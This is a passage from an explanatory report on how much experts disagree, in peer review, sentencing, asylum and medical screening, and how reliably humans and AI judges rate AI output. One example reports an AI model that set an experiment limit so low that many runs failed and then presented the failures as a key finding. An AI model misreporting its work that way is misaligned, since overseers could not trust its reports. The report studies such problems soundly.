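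Legitimate disagreement can still be unfair to the people it affects. Hesselberg's team compare reviewers to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C from one moment to the next, which nobody could trust "however good the reason for the variation". Variety among reviewers gives unusual work more than one chance, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, but defendants can't choose another judge in the same way.

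The US agency that regulates truck safety noticed that companies were paying different fines for identical violations. Investigators from across the country set fines for the same invented cases, and an analysis showed that they weighted legal criteria such as culpability and past conduct differently. Doherty and colleagues describe these as honest differences. Even if no investigator was wrong, companies could fairly complain about unequal fines. The agency had the investigators agree on one formula, which it then gave to all of them.

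### How many judges must be wrong?

In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) shows that disagreement can put a lower limit on error even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose seven judges receive similar cases at random and grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of them. If every case has one right answer and 30% deserve a grant, the judge who grants 60% must be wrong in at least 30% of cases, and the judge who grants 10% in at least 20%. The average error rate across all seven judges is at least 12.9%. Any other share of deserving cases would give a higher minimum average, because 30% is the middle judge's rate.

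The most lenient judge's grant rate is 50 percentage points higher than the strictest judge's. If none of these judges is ever wrong, then at least half of the cases have no single right answer.

Fischman applied this reasoning to 2,593 asylum cases that Chinese applicants brought in New York in 2003, where judges' grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. If every case had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If a fifth of the cases could properly have gone either way, at least 10% were wrong. Every decision could have been right only if at least 84% of the cases could properly have gone either way. That is hard to believe, because asylum cases often depend on whether the applicant is telling the truth, which is a matter of fact even if the judge can't discover it.

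The true figures could be higher, because judges with the same grant rate may still disagree about who deserves asylum.

### Are projects that divide reviewers more successful?

Some researchers defend disagreement for a different reason. A proposal that some reviewers love and others hate may be a risky idea that would be very valuable if it worked. Funders that rank proposals by average score would tend to reject such a proposal.

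Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied 227 biomedical grants awarded between 1999 and 2006, typically with about ten reviewers each. Grants with better average scores led to more citations, and those with the very best scores received about twice the average number. The amount of disagreement among reviewers was unrelated to the number of citations. Citation counts were also no more spread out for grants with divided reviews than for the others. If disagreement marked risky projects, those grants should have had a wider spread, with more failures and more great successes.

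The study couldn't test the most interesting cases, because only 11% of applications won funding. A proposal with one enthusiastic reviewer and nine unimpressed ones would have had too low an average score to be funded. Most of the disagreements Barnett and colleagues could observe involved a critic who gave a poor score to a proposal the others liked. They also note that reviewers may disagree about a proposal's methods or about its goals. Doubts about methods may predict failure, while a dispute about goals may leave room for a large success, so the two effects could cancel out.

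Studies that compare citations among published papers have a similar problem, because reviewer disagreement affects which papers get published. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examined 23,444 submissions and found that divided scores reduced the chance of acceptance for high-scoring and borderline papers, with a sharp drop for the high-scoring papers that divided reviewers most. For low-scoring papers, a little disagreement slightly raised the chance, since one strong supporter helps a paper with a weak average. The low-scoring papers that get published are therefore more likely to have had such a supporter.

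*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) found that published papers whose reviewers expressed stronger opinions were more likely to have had a dissenting reviewer, and that they later received more citations. This links citations to the strength of the reviewers' opinions, not to the disagreement itself, and the reason may simply be that important papers provoke stronger opinions.

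### When everyone makes the same mistake

Experts can also agree because they all make the same mistake. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges never disagree but decide every case wrongly. If a third judge who is always right joins them, two of the three possible pairs of judges will disagree on every case, but the share of wrong decisions will fall from 100% to 67%.

Unanimity is therefore strong evidence only if the experts' errors are independent. Suppose three experts each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will be unanimous on 52% of the questions and right on 98.5% of those. Now suppose that all three get the same 10% of the questions wrong, and that each is independently right on 89% of the rest. Each expert is still right on 80% of the questions, but they are unanimous on 73% of them and right on only 86% of those.

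Experts who trained together or rely on the same misleading sign may share errors before they discuss anything, and discussion can add more. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members may move toward an influential colleague's score, which raises agreement without adding information.

Shared errors are also hard to detect, because asking more people with the same training will only confirm them. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for AI reviewers. Developers train these systems on past reviews and also test them against human judgments, so any mistake the AI has learned from people counts as a correct answer.

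## What makes experts agree more, and what does it cost?

Averaging several experts' independent judgments is the simplest remedy for disagreement, because none of them has to change their mind. But it only removes errors that the experts don't share. Suppose that judges overrate a proposal by 0.5 points on average, and that their scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n judges leaves the bias as it was and divides the variance of the scatter by n:

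mean squared error = 0.5² + 1²/n

| Judges averaged | Error from bias | Error from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Averaging even a thousand judges could not bring the error below 0.25, and their agreement would hide the bias they share. The averages of two separate groups of 25 would typically differ by only about 0.2 points, although both would be about 0.5 points too high. Halving the bias would reduce a single judge's error only from 1.25 to 1.06, but it would reduce the error of a 25-judge average from 0.29 to 0.10.

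Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few judges, but each extra judge costs as much as the last. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) cites one study that found five reviewers gave the best trade-off for grant proposals, and another that found panels were most reliable with about ten members.

### A second examiner or a second radiologist

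Double marking averages two examiners' marks. In the earlier example, with grades 8 marks wide and examiners' errors of 4 marks, one examiner gave the definitive grade 61% of the time. The average of two would match it 72% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 66% if they correlated at 0.5, perhaps because both examiners undervalue the same unusual answers. A second examiner can't bring the average to the definitive mark if the principal examiner is the outlier, as on the history paper where the other examiners gave 11% more of the marks.

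Many breast screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram. The benefit depends on how the program combines their answers. The table covers two readers like the more skilled one in the earlier invented example, each using the middle threshold.

| Who decides | False alarms | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 16% | 84% |
| Either reader can send a woman for tests | 29% | 97% |
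| One reader with a lower threshold | 29% | 93% |
| Average of both readers' suspicion, independent errors | 16% | 97% |
| Average of both readers' suspicion, errors correlated at 0.5 | 16% | 90% |

If either reader can send a woman for tests, the program finds more cancers, but most of the improvement comes from a lower threshold for testing, which a single reader could also adopt. Averaging the two readers' levels of suspicion improves accuracy without adding false alarms, but the gain halves if their errors correlate at 0.5. Some correlation is likely because both readers see the same image, and dense tissue may hide a tumor from both.

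### Does discussion help?

Discussion can pass on information that averaging separate judgments can't, such as the fact that a proof is wrong. It can also spread one member's error to the whole panel. Either way, the members will agree more afterwards, so researchers need to have several panels discuss the same cases and compare their conclusions.

In *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four simulated NIH panels, which drew on the same 25 applications. Each panel discussed only the half of its applications that the assigned reviewers had rated best beforehand. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa.

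| Scores compared | Reviewers in the same panel | Averages of different panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The first row matches the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts that averages of three reviewers will agree at 0.23 if individual reviewers agree at 0.09. After discussion, agreement between the panels' averages was 0.10. The formula would have predicted about 0.79 if the panels had converged on the real merits of the applications.

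One application shows how panels' scores can diverge. Two panels each started with an average score of 3 for it, on a scale where 1 is best. In one panel, the three reviewers had moved to 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three then changed to 5. The other panel's score stayed at 3.

The evidence that discussion drives panels apart is weaker than the evidence that it fails to bring them together. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. For those, the gap between panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The later figures for agreement may also be lower because they cover only the better-rated applications, whose scores span a narrower range. But Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels assessed the same 65 applications, and discussion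 did not make the scores more reliable there either. Similarly, when doctors review hospital care in pairs, talking over a case makes the partners agree much more with each other but hardly more with other pairs.

Panel meetings also change few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Bieri and colleagues compared the Swiss National Science Foundation's decisions on 134 fellowship applications with a ranking based only on two panel members' written scores. The two agreed on 87% of all applications and on 73% of those that the panels discussed. Some agreement was automatic because the panels started from the same scores.

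Dropping the meetings would have saved about $91,000 in 2019, or 55% of the cost of evaluation, and 31 hours of meeting time. But the panels funded 60% of female applicants, compared with the 52% who would have been funded based on the written scores. Bieri and colleagues suggest that panelists may have had the foundation's aim of promoting women in mind.

Organizers can reduce social pressure by collecting private estimates before and after a discussion. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, did this with seven wildlife experts. Conservationists wanted to release the sihek, a Guam kingfisher extinct in the wild, on a remote Pacific atoll, and needed to know how likely the birds were to bring diseases with them. The experts made their estimates alone, saw one another's answers without names, discussed them online and could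 then revise their own.

Ewen and colleagues measured disagreement as the insurance audit did, as the difference between two experts' answers divided by their average. Between the two rounds, disagreement rose on nine of the 20 estimates, fell on seven and did not change on four. On average, it rose by about 5 percentage points. Even in the second round, it exceeded 100% on 15 of the estimates, while the underwriters' disagreement was 55%.

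That comparison is unfair to the wildlife experts, because this measure exaggerates disagreement about unlikely events. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 4%, their disagreement on this measure is 120%. The experts also had no training session beforehand, and nobody knows the right answers, so some estimates may have become more accurate as they moved apart. Still, people who could revise in private did not converge, which suggests that some of the convergence in grant panels comes from having to announce a final score in front of colleagues.

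### Telling reviewers how they compare

Reviewers rarely find out whether they are harsher than their colleagues, so telling them seems an obvious and inexpensive way to improve agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of this at Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder of health projects. Nineteen reviewers got two reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's, one before the review period and one while they could still change their scores. Another 22 got a single general report on the committee's scores.

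| | Individual feedback | General feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores, 2017 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores, 2018 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The scores ran from 1 to 10. The gap narrowed in both groups, and the difference between the two improvements could have been due to chance. Every reviewer got some kind of report, so the trial can't show whether the general improvement came from the reports, another year's experience or a different set of proposals. Agreement on whether proposals were eligible improved only in the group with general feedback, but Hesselberg and colleagues think this result is an artifact.

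Individual feedback may have had little effect because reviewers learned how their scores compared with the committee's, but not how to interpret the criteria or how much weight to give each one. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that bringing reviewers' scores closer to the average distribution might raise agreement, but probably not by much.

Training can teach people to use a scale. In another trial that the 2021 article describes, people who watched an 11-minute video reached an intraclass correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for those who got only written instructions. But the task was only to match descriptions to the right points on the scale, not to read a proposal and decide which description fitted it.

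Even after the improvement at Foundation Dam, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.43, which implies 0.20 for one reviewer. Reaching 0.75 would take about 12 reviewers per proposal.

### Sentencing by guideline

Rules reduce disagreement by taking choices away from the experts. The United States tried this with federal judges after studies such as the Second Circuit experiment had shown how widely their sentences differed. Guidelines that took effect in November 1987 set out a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offense on one axis and the defendant's criminal record on the other. Each box contains a range of sentences whose maximum is only 25% above the minimum, and judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

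*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges in courts that assign cases at random. The expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The drop in months was proportionally smaller because sentences had become longer. A sentencing grid that narrows the range for each kind of case should also reduce pattern noise, but a comparison of averages can't confirm that.

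In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the sentencing guidelines could only be advisory, and two decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges had doubled. In Yang's 2013 draft, which used a different sample, defendants whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months before *Booker* and 5.3 extra months after the 2007 decisions.

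Judges used their new freedom in different ways. In a study of ten Boston judges cited in the draft, some went below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, roughly as often as before, while others did so in as many as 53%. The United States Sentencing Commission (2019) later compared judges in 30 cities. VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities* reports that the Commission found differences between judges had grown in 25 of those cities.

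### What the guidelines cost

*Free at Last?* recounts critics' arguments that the guidelines were rigid and moved power from judges to prosecutors. If the charge largely determines the sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge decides much of the punishment. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two prosecutors who charge the same defendant differently, one with an offense that carries a ten-year minimum and the other with an offense that leads to five years. Their study did not measure such differences, so the total disparity may have fallen by less than the disparity between judges. Prosecutors also choose charges less publicly than judges choose sentences.

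Yang found that prosecutors seem to decide whether to seek mandatory minimum sentences partly based on which judge has the case. Some apparent differences between judges may therefore come from prosecutors, and tighter rules for judges would not remove them.

The other main criticism is that rules treat unlike cases alike. *Gall and Kimbrough*, which presents the view of federal defense lawyers, accuses the commission that wrote the guidelines of pursuing "mindless uniformity". Suppose one robber deserves two years and another six because of a difference the rule ignores, and the rule gives both four. Every judge agrees, but each sentence is wrong by two years, for a mean squared error of 4. If judges took the difference into account and were right on average, but their sentences varied with a standard deviation of one year, the mean squared error would be 1. With a standard deviation of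 three years, it would be 9, and the rule would be more accurate.

A rule can also be too harsh for everyone. A commentator told Law360 that differences between judges since *Booker* had generally come from judges trying to be more lenient than "overly severe guidelines". If the guidelines were too severe, following them more closely would reduce noise but increase bias toward harsh sentences.

In a 2010 survey that Yang's draft cites, 75% of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred mandatory ones. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but at least one supporter of strict guidelines changed his mind. In 1987, when he was a senior Justice Department official, Stephen Trott urged the commission to leave judges little discretion. Seven years later, as a judge, he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease".

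Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller defend binding sentencing guidelines, arguing that they still leave judges substantial discretion. They also argue that without binding guidelines, Congress may rely more on mandatory minimum sentences, which can be harsher and even more rigid.

### Structured interviews and separate scores

Institutions can also control how experts reach a judgment without dictating the answer. In a structured job interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a set scale. Research on hiring has generally found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured conversations, which is evidence of greater accuracy as well as greater agreement.

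Scoring the parts of a judgment separately helps for the same reason as averaging judges: independent errors partly cancel. If an interviewer scores four answers with independent errors of 1 point each, the average has a typical error of 0.5. But if a confident handshake raises all four scores by a point, the average is also a point too high. Interviewers should therefore score each answer before moving on to the next, so that a general impression is less likely to affect every score.

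Kahneman introduced a version of this method in the Israeli army. Interviewers rated recruits on six traits, one at a time, and only then gave an overall impression. By his account, both the sum of the ratings and the overall impression predicted soldiers' performance better than the old interviews had. However, he was comparing a new procedure with an earlier one, and recruits had not been randomly assigned to the two.

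Scoring each part of a judgment separately can't make up for missing knowledge. Ewen and colleagues split the risk from each disease into up to four questions, such as how likely a bird was to arrive infected and how many birds would then die, and the experts still disagreed widely on every part. Structure also has a similar drawback to rules, because an interviewer who must stick to a list of questions may not pursue an unexpected answer that matters.

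### Which remedies have strong evidence?

Averaging has the strongest support, because its effect on independent errors follows from arithmetic and matches what researchers find when they add raters. How much a second examiner or radiologist helps depends on how many errors the two share. There is also good evidence that binding rules make judges agree more. Differences between judges narrowed under the sentencing guidelines and widened when the guidelines became advisory, though this doesn't show that the sentences became fairer.

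Structured interviews have the advantage that researchers have tested them against later performance. The argument for individual feedback is mainly that it seems plausible, and the one randomized trial gives it little support. Discussion reliably brings a panel's members into agreement, but their agreement is poor evidence that another panel would reach the same decision. A funder can still use meetings to correct factual mistakes if it records everyone's independent scores first and asks reviewers to explain any later change.

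## How reliable are experts when they judge the output of AI?

AI developers use expert ratings to train their systems, to test them, and to check the software that grades them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the training of another AI system. For tests, experts write an answer key or rate the answers themselves. Because rating by hand is slow, developers often have a language model grade the answers and check its grades against people's. In *Thomson*, for example, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) set up automated tests for a legal and tax model to match human judgments as closely as possible.

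Developers usually average the ratings and often don't report how well the raters agreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which most major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback gave no agreement figures in their methods sections. The paper also points out that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field, so a few experts can strongly influence it.

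### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists practiced using the rating scales in a 90-minute session, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

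| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Making the AI's limits clear | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| All ratings pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 |

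The pooled single-rater ICC (0.269) is higher than the average of the eight separate ones (0.21). This is probably because pooling counts differences between qualities as differences between cases, and a wider range of cases raises the ICC.

Agreement was lowest on the three qualities most closely tied to safety. For the two harm ratings, this is probably partly due to range restriction. The psychiatrists' harm scores for a reply were on average about 0.47 points from their mean, slightly closer together than their scores in general (0.52). The ICC compares differences between replies with disagreement between raters, so a low ICC despite such small gaps means that most replies got similar harm scores.

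The scores were furthest apart on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts (both 0.60 points from the mean) and closest on replies about ADHD (0.46). The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. Expert C gave 92% of the replies a 2, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Expert C scored low almost regardless of Expert A's score, which doesn't fit Jafari and colleagues' claim that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. Expert C later explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Stating in the scoring guide whether this reminder is required would probably remove much of the disagreement, though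 somebody would still have to decide whether to require it.

In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed those that couldn't. Expert B cared more about whether the reply would lead the person to seek help or to close the chat. Expert C stressed culture and how little a chatbot knows about a user's circumstances. These accounts fit the differences in how harshly they rated overall, but experts often describe their own judgment inaccurately, as the study of faculty salaries showed. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how many of their other disagreements would recur on a second reading.

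How to interpret Expert C's scores also depends on which way the harm scales ran. Jafari and colleagues say that 5 was the best score on every quality, but later treat high harm scores as meaning more harm. Expert C, a psychiatrist, gave average scores above 4.7 on both harm scales, which would mean the replies were nearly harmless if 5 was the best score. Only if high scores meant more harm do they support the conclusion that Expert C found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the other experts did.

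The study shows that qualified experts can disagree this much, but three psychiatrists are too few to estimate how much psychiatrists disagree in general. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, and the researchers deliberately chose people with different specialties and outlooks. A panel without Expert C might have agreed much more about the AI's limits. If other psychiatrists do disagree this much, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of about eight psychiatrists.

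### Forty-five scientists review the reviewers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms, 908 in all.

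| Question | Criticisms compared | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1, an alternative to kappa that stays high when one answer is rare, and call the agreement on correctness and evidence almost perfect. But like the adjusted kappa for the dogs' eyes, AC1 can be high even when raters disagree about the rare answer. If both scientists rejected about equally many criticisms, these figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other did too only about 36% of the time. When one found the evidence insufficient, the other agreed about 18% of the time. They agreed much more reliably on which criticisms were sound.

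The next table compares three AI reviewers with the human reviewers whom the scientists considered the best and worst for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Top rating on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
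| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewer made fewer incorrect criticisms than the AI reviewers, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more significant. Newer models have since replaced all three AI models, so the results probably understate what AI reviewers can do now.

The scientists' disagreements don't invalidate the comparison, because random errors partly cancel over hundreds of criticisms, but a preference shared by the scientists could bias it. For example, the AI reviewers had to support every criticism with quotations, so if the scientists liked that format, all the AI reviewers' scores would be higher.

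The AI reviewers could also make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter test for the AI, but the limit could equally have helped it, since a reviewer who lists only the five most important problems will have a better average rating than one who adds minor points. The best human reviewers received 544 top ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so the humans gave authors about twice as many fully useful criticisms.

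AI reviewers repeated each other much more than humans did. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. So when three AI reviewers agree, an editor has less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

### Which of two answers is better?

In preference training, as in comparative judgment of essays, raters only choose between answers. The labelers OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

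A recent figure is almost the same. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35). The similarity to 2022 doesn't rule out an improvement in rating, because judging long research reports is a different task and newer models' answers may be closer in quality.

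The same paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these choices, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7% accuracy, is near the limit. But a model can predict an expert's choice better than another expert does. Suppose 80% of experts prefer the first report in every pair. Two experts will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always chooses the majority's favorite will match a randomly chosen expert 80% of the time. With 71.4% agreement, the ceiling for predicting one expert's choice could be anywhere from 71% to 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The paper's model may therefore have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

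### Experts as a check on automated graders

The same reasoning explains how an automated grader can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and two AI graders marked whether answers to questions on subjects such as sepsis and cardiology stated, contradicted or omitted particular claims. Kappa was 0.48 between two experts, 0.59 between an expert and one AI grader, and 0.55 between an expert and the other. If two experts' labels correlate at 0.48, an error-free grader could correlate with each of them at up to 0.69, the square root of 0.48. A grader can therefore score above 0.48 by being more consistent than an expert. The researchers say their result doesn't show that the AI graders are superior.

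Before the study, the researchers set minimum levels of agreement among the experts, 0.80 and 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, as a condition for calling a grader adequate. The experts reached only 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.49 on the full three-way choice. Agreement ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology. By these standards, the experts' labels were too inconsistent to show that the grader was adequate, however well it did.

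The experts' labels also left the main result uncertain. One AI grader estimated that one set of answers covered 10 percentage points more of the claims than another set. The experts had judged only some of the questions, and correcting the estimate with their labels raised it to 15.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.9 to 33.0.

People can still catch problems that an automated grader may miss. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a bathroom design task in which GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. The center built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

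### Errors in the answer key

Many AI tests have one official answer per question, even when people disagree about it. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected several people's answers to the questions in two tests that require no expertise. In one, paid online workers judged whether short sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible. Noise in the labels changed people's measured scores by almost 10 percent in some cases, and ChatGPT's by more than 4 percent.

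Their estimates of pattern noise are less informative because the measure they designed captures how much the level of disagreement varies from question to question. If people split evenly on every question, it would show no pattern noise.

Label errors can shrink the measured differences between AI systems or reverse them. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect model will score 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time will score about 86% if its errors are unrelated to those in the key, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4. But a model that has learned the key's mistakes could score 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time.

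Tests written by experts can also be flawed. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that the research group Epoch AI had begun publishing reviews of AI tests. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported eight more verdicts in the same publication: one test was verified, three were flawed, and four had too little information to judge. Eight tests are too few to show how common flaws are, and a test can have problems other than wrong answers.

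### Grading AI on real work

Epoch AI also graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would have been a poor guide to which model does Epoch's work better.

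Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the October round of this test scored work by the share of the employee requirements it met. They count a score of 65% as a failure, because someone still has to find and fix every mistake. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A grader who didn't understand the experiment could easily have accepted that conclusion.

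In the October round, each model got one attempt at each of 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. If a model's score on a task typically varied by 20 points between attempts, the average scores of two equally good models over 11 tasks would differ by at least 17 points about 5% of the time. A gap as large as November's is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but its exact size is uncertain. The gap also reflects what Epoch values in its own work, and another employer might weigh the same strengths and mistakes differently.

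### How the figures compare with older fields

| Measure | Experts judging AI output or reviews | Experts in older fields |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for one rater | Mental health replies: 0.27 | NIH grant applications: 0.34; journal manuscripts: 0.34, or 0.23 with larger studies given more weight |
| Kappa | Claims in answers: 0.48; better of two reports: 0.43; correctness of criticisms: 0.28 | DSM-5 diagnoses: median 0.46; journal manuscripts: 0.17 |
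| Same choice between two items | Research reports: 71% | Conference papers: 61% |

Experts seem to agree about AI output roughly as well as reviewers agree about research or psychiatrists agree about diagnoses. But few of these figures are strictly comparable. Kappa for whether criticisms were correct is low partly because few were incorrect. Differences in harshness lowered agreement on the conference papers but not on the research reports, where each expert saw both reports in a pair.

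The grades given by Diederich's essay readers correlated at 0.31, which makes the readers look only slightly more consistent than the psychiatrists. But unlike the psychiatrists' ICC, that correlation ignores differences in how harshly the readers graded. English examiners' results are even harder to compare, because they measure agreement with a senior examiner's mark.

The eight specialists who examined suspected melanomas agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.70. They were sorting tissue into categories they had used for decades, whereas rating chatbot replies is new and has no settled standards. Researchers can also follow melanoma patients to see whose diagnosis was right. The users in the mental health study were invented, so no outcome can show which psychiatrist judged the replies best.

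## Which findings carry over to people supervising AI, and which do not?

People supervise an AI system when they rate answers used to train it, grade its tests or approve its work. A finding about expert judgment should carry over to this work if its cause is still present. For example, two reviewers who weigh originality and rigor differently will disagree about a paper whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. One difference is that developers train AI systems to produce whatever raters approve, while a pathologist's judgment has no effect on what is in the biopsy.

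### Low agreement and borderline cases

Experts will probably keep disagreeing about open-ended AI work, because they still have to weigh several qualities without a settled standard, as the psychiatrists did when they rated chatbot replies. Developers can't always fix this by asking narrower questions than "Is this good?" In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated AI reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights on separate criteria, such as comprehensiveness. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 to 0.14.

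Raters should also agree more on clear cases than on borderline ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. Language models that act as judges are also less consistent on borderline cases. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) told 15 of them that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. They were more likely to accept this when their original preference was weak.

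As models improve, though, fewer answers may be obviously bad and more comparisons may be close, so agreement among raters could fall even if they are as careful as before.

### Panels that share mistakes

Averaging can't remove errors that all the raters share, and this is as true of AI judges as of people. A developer might hope to avoid shared errors by combining judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, mainly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, two judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth:

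effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct and included many questions that had divided those people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But human annotators were more independent on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset.

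*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Asking one model repeatedly can add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from one small model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so nine votes would provide barely more evidence than one.

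### Learning without feedback

Raters who never learn how things turned out probably improve little with practice. Someone who approves a chatbot's medical advice, for example, rarely hears whether the patient recovered. Feedback is better for work that quickly succeeds or fails, such as a program that runs or crashes. Even then, a security flaw in the program may go unnoticed for years.

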